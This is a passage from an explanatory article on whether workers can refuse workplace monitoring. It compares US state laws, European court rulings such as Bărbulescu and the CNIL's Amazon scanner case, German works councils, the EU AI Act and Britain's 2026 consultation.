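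The Farm Bureau argued that AB 1883 would severely restrict productivity monitoring and worksite access controls. The signed law restricts them only when the tool uses AI to infer emotions or collect neural data, so an employer may still time every task.

### Bills in other states

Unions want other legislatures to copy California. In a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation, called on her state to act. Some proposals would go further towards a right to refuse, such as Maine's LD 61, a 2025 bill that aimed to let workers decline to install an employer's monitoring apps on their own phones.

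Several states have instead limited the quotas that monitoring enforces, while still allowing the monitoring itself. Under a California law in force since 2022, large warehouses must disclose their quotas, and workers do not have to meet one that would stop them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. New York, Minnesota and Washington have passed similar laws.

States have found it easiest to grant workers a full right to refuse when employers had little to lose. Wisconsin in 2006, and several other states since, barred employers from requiring workers to get microchip implants, which hardly any American company has ever asked its staff to do.

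## When does European and British law let a worker refuse?

A European worker usually has no more right than an American one to refuse a monitoring assistant. European workers are better protected at an earlier stage, because their employer must be able to justify the monitoring, whatever staff have signed. If the justification is good enough, everyone has to accept the tool; otherwise the employer has to stop the monitoring.

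Judges and data regulators decide whether the employer needs the data for a legitimate purpose and whether the intrusion is proportionate to it. In Germany and some other countries, the employer also needs a works council's agreement. The EU has banned a few uses of AI at work. Britain mostly relies on the test of need and proportionality, though its government consulted in 2026 on giving workers' representatives a bigger say.

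### Private messages on a work account

In 2007 a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, for sending private messages at work. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers and recorded his messages for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, it produced 45 pages of transcripts, which included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and messages to his brother.

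Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal. In September 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to 6, that they had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban on personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read what he wrote. The Court held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

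Under the judgment, national courts should check whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring and its extent, how intrusive it was, what reasons the employer had, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They should also consider what happened to the worker as a result and what safeguards existed, but none of these factors depends on whether the worker agreed.

The Court can rule only against states, so Bărbulescu did not get his job back. Ten years after his dismissal, it awarded him €1,365 for his costs. The case matters because of its effect on courts in the 46 countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, including Britain.

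Later cases show how much monitoring can pass the same test. In 2019 the Court accepted ten days of filming at the tills of a Spanish supermarket, using hidden cameras the cashiers had not been told about, after the manager found large unexplained losses. In 2022 it accepted, by four votes to three, a Portuguese drug company's dismissal of a salesman based on data from a GPS tracker in his company car. He had complained unsuccessfully to the data regulator about the tracker. It helped the company's case that the Portuguese courts had relied only on the distances he drove and not on where he went.

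### Amazon's scanners in France

In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over how it used records from workers' scanners. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's heavy workload and high targets could justify the scanners themselves (*Employee monitoring*, 2024).

The regulator objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans, and to how long it kept the data. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned much of the decision, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

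| What Amazon did | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun": flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it tracked storage work to the second | Lawful, because it looked for errors and did not set a pace |
| "Idle time": flagged a scanner unused for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignored shorter pauses and legal breaks |
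| "Latency": recorded gaps of one to ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |
| Kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The CNIL's main argument was that Amazon already had enough data without the three indicators. Supervisors could see in real time who was struggling or who could move to another task, so they did not need a month of detailed data to help anyone. For weekly appraisals and training, the CNIL thought each worker's weekly totals were enough.

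The court seems right about the fast-scan indicator, which flags haste and could even protect a worker from hurrying. Its reasoning on idle time is weaker. A ten-minute gap may mean that a shelf has jammed, or that a worker felt unwell and now has to explain that to a supervisor. The CNIL and the court seem to have disagreed partly about the facts of the latency indicator. The CNIL said it could catch any short pause, while the court found that it operated only around breaks.

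Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect, but said it would drop the fast-scan indicator and raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes. After the court's ruling, Amazon was no longer legally required to make either change.

After the appeal, the only monitoring practice at the centre of the Amazon case that remained unlawful was keeping too much data for too long. Amazon did not contest smaller breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and letting several people share one account for the video system. The appeal also corrects a common reading of the case, found in Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a commentary on the 2023 decision, that Amazon's surveillance of its warehouse workers was illegitimate.

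The court cut the fine to €15 million, which Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* still ranks 37th among 3,050 fines under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. A picker could not have refused the scanner at any stage. The inspections took place in November 2019, so the workers waited six years to learn which of the indicators their employer could lawfully use.

### When one worker can object

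Article 21 of the GDPR gives individuals something close to a right to refuse. A person can object to a use of their data "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. For example, a delivery driver hiding from a violent former partner could object to a tracker that shows colleagues where she is.

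The right to object applies when an employer relies on its legitimate interests, but not when it relies on the employment contract or a legal duty. Employers choose the ground, so a careful one can limit when its staff can object. Workers must also explain their particular situation, much as Americans do when asking for a religious or medical exemption, so simply disliking cameras would probably not be enough.

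Workers can also demand a copy of their data. An Irish researcher recommends such requests in RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* because an employer has to disclose what it collects and on what legal basis, and an employer's refusal becomes evidence for a complaint. A worker who gets the data may learn that the employer had no good reason to collect it. The researcher still thinks collective channels matter more, since few workers can risk being the test case.

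### The works council's say in Germany

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees". Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has applied this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer did not buy it for that purpose.

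The broader reading makes sense because workers feel pressure when their employer could be watching, even if nobody is. An employer's intentions are also hard to prove and easy to change. Burger King's assurance that Patty does not score individuals would therefore not be enough in Germany, where the council could insist on a binding agreement about what the software may count and who sees the results.

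The court has applied the rule widely. In 2018 it applied it to an ordinary spreadsheet that recorded attendance. In July 2024 it applied it to headsets that a clothing chain's shop staff used to talk to one another, because managers could listen in at any time, even though the system recorded nothing. The shop's works council still lost the headset case because the chain ran the system centrally, so the right to negotiate belonged to the company-wide council.

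If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose a neutral chair, or a labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The board's decision binds both sides like an agreement, though a court can overturn it if the board exceeded its discretion.

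If a delivery company wants to keep van clips for 31 days and use them in appraisals, and the council wants them deleted at the end of each shift, the board might allow seven days and forbid their use in appraisals. It could also approve the cameras over the council's objection, so the council does not have a veto. The council's bargaining power comes from the delay and expense the employer faces. The employer may not start using the cameras until the two sides agree or the board decides, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead anyway. The employer also pays for the board, and since 2021 the council has been able to call in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

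This system gives individual workers a limited right to refuse. Under German case law, an instruction that burdens employees is ineffective if the employer needed the council's agreement and did not get it, so in principle a worker may ignore it. Once the council has agreed, a worker who still objects is in the same position as any other union member or employee whose representatives accepted a tool.

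Works agreements also protect workers less in court than they appear to. In a 2023 Federal Labour Court case, an employer relied on video from a gate camera to support its claim that a foundry worker had left before an extra shift and still claimed pay for it. A works agreement barred the employer from analysing such data by individual, but the court held that judges could still consider the video, even if the filming had breached data protection law. The reasoning is understandable where the misconduct is deliberate, but it weakens employers' incentive to keep their promises about data.

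The other large gap is coverage, since only about four in ten employees in Germany's private sector have a works council, and small firms rarely have one.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court considered a case in which the employer could not see the data from its staff's use of ChatGPT. The company let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser, but they had to open private accounts and pay any charges themselves. It published guidelines and told staff to say when they had used AI in their work. Its group works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines until the two sides had negotiated.

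The court refused. ChatGPT's maker might record what the staff typed, but the company could not use those records to monitor anyone because it had no access to them. The browser could also record visits to the site, but the council had already agreed to the browser. Employees had to disclose their AI use, so managers did learn who was using it, but they learned this from the employees and not from a technical device.

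The decision fits the reason for the rule, since a record that the employer cannot open puts little pressure on workers. But it rewards a company for providing less. If the company had bought accounts for its staff and could check who logged in, as Accenture does with its senior staff, it would almost certainly have needed the council's agreement. Because it left employees to open private accounts, it avoided negotiating, and each employee had to accept a technology company's terms alone. A lower court made the decision on an urgent application, so other courts need not follow it.

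### The EU's ban on reading emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like California's new law, the ban applies even when workers consent.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre breaks the law if it tracks its agents' anger through webcams or voice recognition. The ban does not cover software that judges an agent's mood from typed messages. It also does not cover software that detects tiredness, such as a drowsiness alarm in a truck, because the Act does not treat pain and fatigue as emotions.

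Patty's word count would probably also be lawful under this ban, but a version that inferred friendliness from a cashier's tone would be much harder to defend.

The Act also classes AI as "high-risk" if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use such a system, follow the maker's instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

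Even then, employers will only have to inform workers. A worker who learns that a high-risk system will rate her from Monday gains time to complain or organise, but no right to refuse. The GDPR already requires employers to tell workers how their data is used, so the delay harms workers less on this point than on oversight and explanations.

### Rules for platform workers

The EU's strongest rules on algorithms at work protect people who get jobs through apps, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while they are not working, or predicting whether they will organise. It also forbids platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of biometric data, though they may check that a driver's face matches the one on the account.

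The directive's preamble states that platform workers often have no genuine free choice about consent, because of the imbalance of power, and concludes that platforms should not rely on it. A platform that wanted a driver's data would therefore have to show why it needed the data.

A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can get a written explanation and ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. These rules also cover self-employed workers, which makes them broader than California's SB 947, whose drafters dropped account closures. They would also have helped the Uber drivers who had to go to court in Amsterdam.

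Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is too soon for a reliable count of those that did, because the Commission normally starts proceedings against late countries some weeks after a deadline. Many probably missed it, judging by the EU's whistleblower directive. In January 2022, the month after that directive's deadline, the Commission wrote to 24 of the 27 member states because they had not fully adopted it. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has turned it into law.

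No comparable EU-wide rules yet protect employees outside platforms. In December 2025 the European Parliament, which cannot normally draft EU laws itself, asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. The law it requested would ban processing data on emotions and private conversations, and require a person to make decisions on matters such as dismissal and pay. The Commission has consulted unions and employers about a Quality Jobs Act that could contain such rules, and planned to propose it by the end of 2026.

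### Britain's choice of a code, a duty or guidance

Britain's Labour Party promised before taking office that employers would have to consult and negotiate over surveillance technology. In government, it asked for views between 8 July and 30 September 2026 on whether and how to act. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) sets out three options for England, Wales and Scotland, and adds that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not show a clear problem.

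| Option | What the employer would have to do | What could happen if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice, with guidance | Nothing new by law, but the code would set standards for explaining tools and involving workers | A tribunal could raise a worker's compensation by up to 25%, if the worker won another claim |
| B. Legal duty to consult and negotiate | Talk to a union or elected representatives before introducing a tool, and try to agree | Workers' side could go to a tribunal, which might award compensation |
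| C. Guidance alone | Nothing new | Nothing new |

Under option A, a worker would first have to win a claim such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. If an employer introduced keystroke logging without explaining it and then used the logs to dismiss someone unfairly, a tribunal could raise a £10,000 award to as much as £12,500. A worker who disliked the logging but kept the job would get nothing. According to the consultation, people who are not legally employees, including many app-based drivers, can bring fewer kinds of claim and so would gain less from a code.

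Option B would come closer to the German system, but without its conciliation board. An employer would have to negotiate "with a view to agreement" but could go ahead if none was reached. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* overstates the proposal by suggesting that employers may have to ask permission. The consultation does raise the possibility of requiring agreement in certain high-risk cases, and it also asks whether a tool should be suspended until proper consultation has taken place. Those two ideas would do more for workers than the rest of the option.

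It is hard to decide when a duty to consult workers begins. The government points out that a company usually announces a mass redundancy once, but introduces monitoring tools through pilots and software updates. An employer might consult workers about a headset that answers recipe questions and later switch on a feature that counts polite phrases. Germany has the same problem, but its rule covers both the introduction and the use of a device, so the works council can reopen the matter when the use changes.

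The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, reminded ministers of their promise by quoting its original wording in *Make Work Pay*. The promise made consultation and negotiation the minimum and protected existing union agreements on surveillance. Only option B would fulfil it. The TUC also cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey is old and covers one union, though there is no obvious reason to think that confidence has risen sharply since.

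The Communication Workers Union, which represents postal and telecoms staff, argued that monitoring also hurts employers because it increases stress, sickness absence and staff turnover, all of which cost money (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026). The government's own document makes a similar point about excessive monitoring. Research evidence is stronger for the link with stress than for any claim about cost.

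Employers' representatives have focused on the burden of new rules. In *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, the British Retail Consortium told its members that the government had originally planned to present the code as its lead proposal. The published version states no preference. Margolis and Drury (2026), of the employment law firm Littler, advise that the effect on employers will depend on the details. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) consider whether the proposals would clarify the law or only add complexity, since privacy, equality and employment law already apply.

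That last concern is partly justified. British employers must already assess the risks of intrusive monitoring, and workers subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects can ask for a person to intervene, so a code that repeated these duties would add little. But existing law seldom requires employers to discuss a new tool with their staff before buying it. Option B would require this.

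The government's case that monitoring is growing is weaker than it looks. Its consultation compares a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations monitored digital activity, with one in five in the ICO's 2023 research. But the ICO asked members of the public whether they thought an employer had monitored them, so the two figures measure different things. The consultation also reports estimates of monitoring ranging from 20% to 85%.

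The government had not announced a decision by 3 December, when Hodge (2026) described the matter as still under consideration in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*. None of the consultation's 68 questions is directly about whether an individual worker should be able to refuse a tool.

### Does Europe protect workers better?

Companies' behaviour is the best evidence that European law makes a difference. Meta did not run its recording software on its European staff, and Accenture exempted employees in 12 European countries from its count of logins. Both companies could have applied one policy everywhere. Some other products reach Europe unchanged, and nobody publishes a list of those that employers decided not to use, so these examples may overstate the law's effect.

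In surveys, a smaller share of workers in the EU than in the United States say that software monitors their performance, though the questions differ. Differences within Europe are larger. Romanian workers report cameras about ten times as often as German workers. The GDPR applies equally in both countries, so it cannot explain the low German figure on its own. Works councils, national law and the kinds of work people do may be part of the explanation.

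The GDPR also requires employers to tell workers about monitoring, yet many workers in the Joint Research Centre's survey did not report being told. Some may have missed a notice in a staff handbook, but a notice they never saw would not have helped them object.

In *Navigating workers' data rights in the digital age*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Abraha (2025) argues that general data protection laws suit workplaces badly, partly because they treat workers like consumers. A worker cannot change jobs as easily as a customer who dislikes a shop's privacy policy can go to another shop. The German scholar Spiros Simitis called for separate rules for employment more than three decades ago, and international bodies later adopted some, but none is binding. Abraha recommends specific workplace laws and collective control over data. The German system comes closer to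 this than the GDPR does.

Enforcement is patchy. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* reports 78 fines in 2025 for privacy breaches of all kinds, but the regulator published only ten of that year's decisions. Most cases went through a simplified procedure for legally straightforward matters, which caps fines at €20,000. The CNIL has issued 38 more sanctions under this procedure since June 2026. Other employers can learn little from a small, unpublished fine, even if it corrects the employer that was fined.

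CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions, 55 times the final Amazon fine. A company expecting a penalty of that size has good reason to change its systems everywhere in Europe.

Fines go to the state, however, so Amazon's French warehouse staff got nothing from the €15 million. They could sue for damages under the GDPR, but each would have to prove harm. The drivers in the Illinois fingerprint case did not have to prove harm, and BNSF's settlement came to about $1,600 for each of them before legal fees.

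For a worker who refuses, the rules on dismissal probably matter more than any of this. European employers generally need a valid reason to dismiss an established employee, while most American employers do not. In Britain, employees must work for two years before they can claim unfair dismissal, and from 1 January 2027 this falls to six months. A tribunal would consider whether the employer acted reasonably, including how it treated the worker's objection and whether it looked for an alternative. An employee who refuses a camera that the employer can justify may still lose the case, and one in the first few months of a job will usually have no claim.
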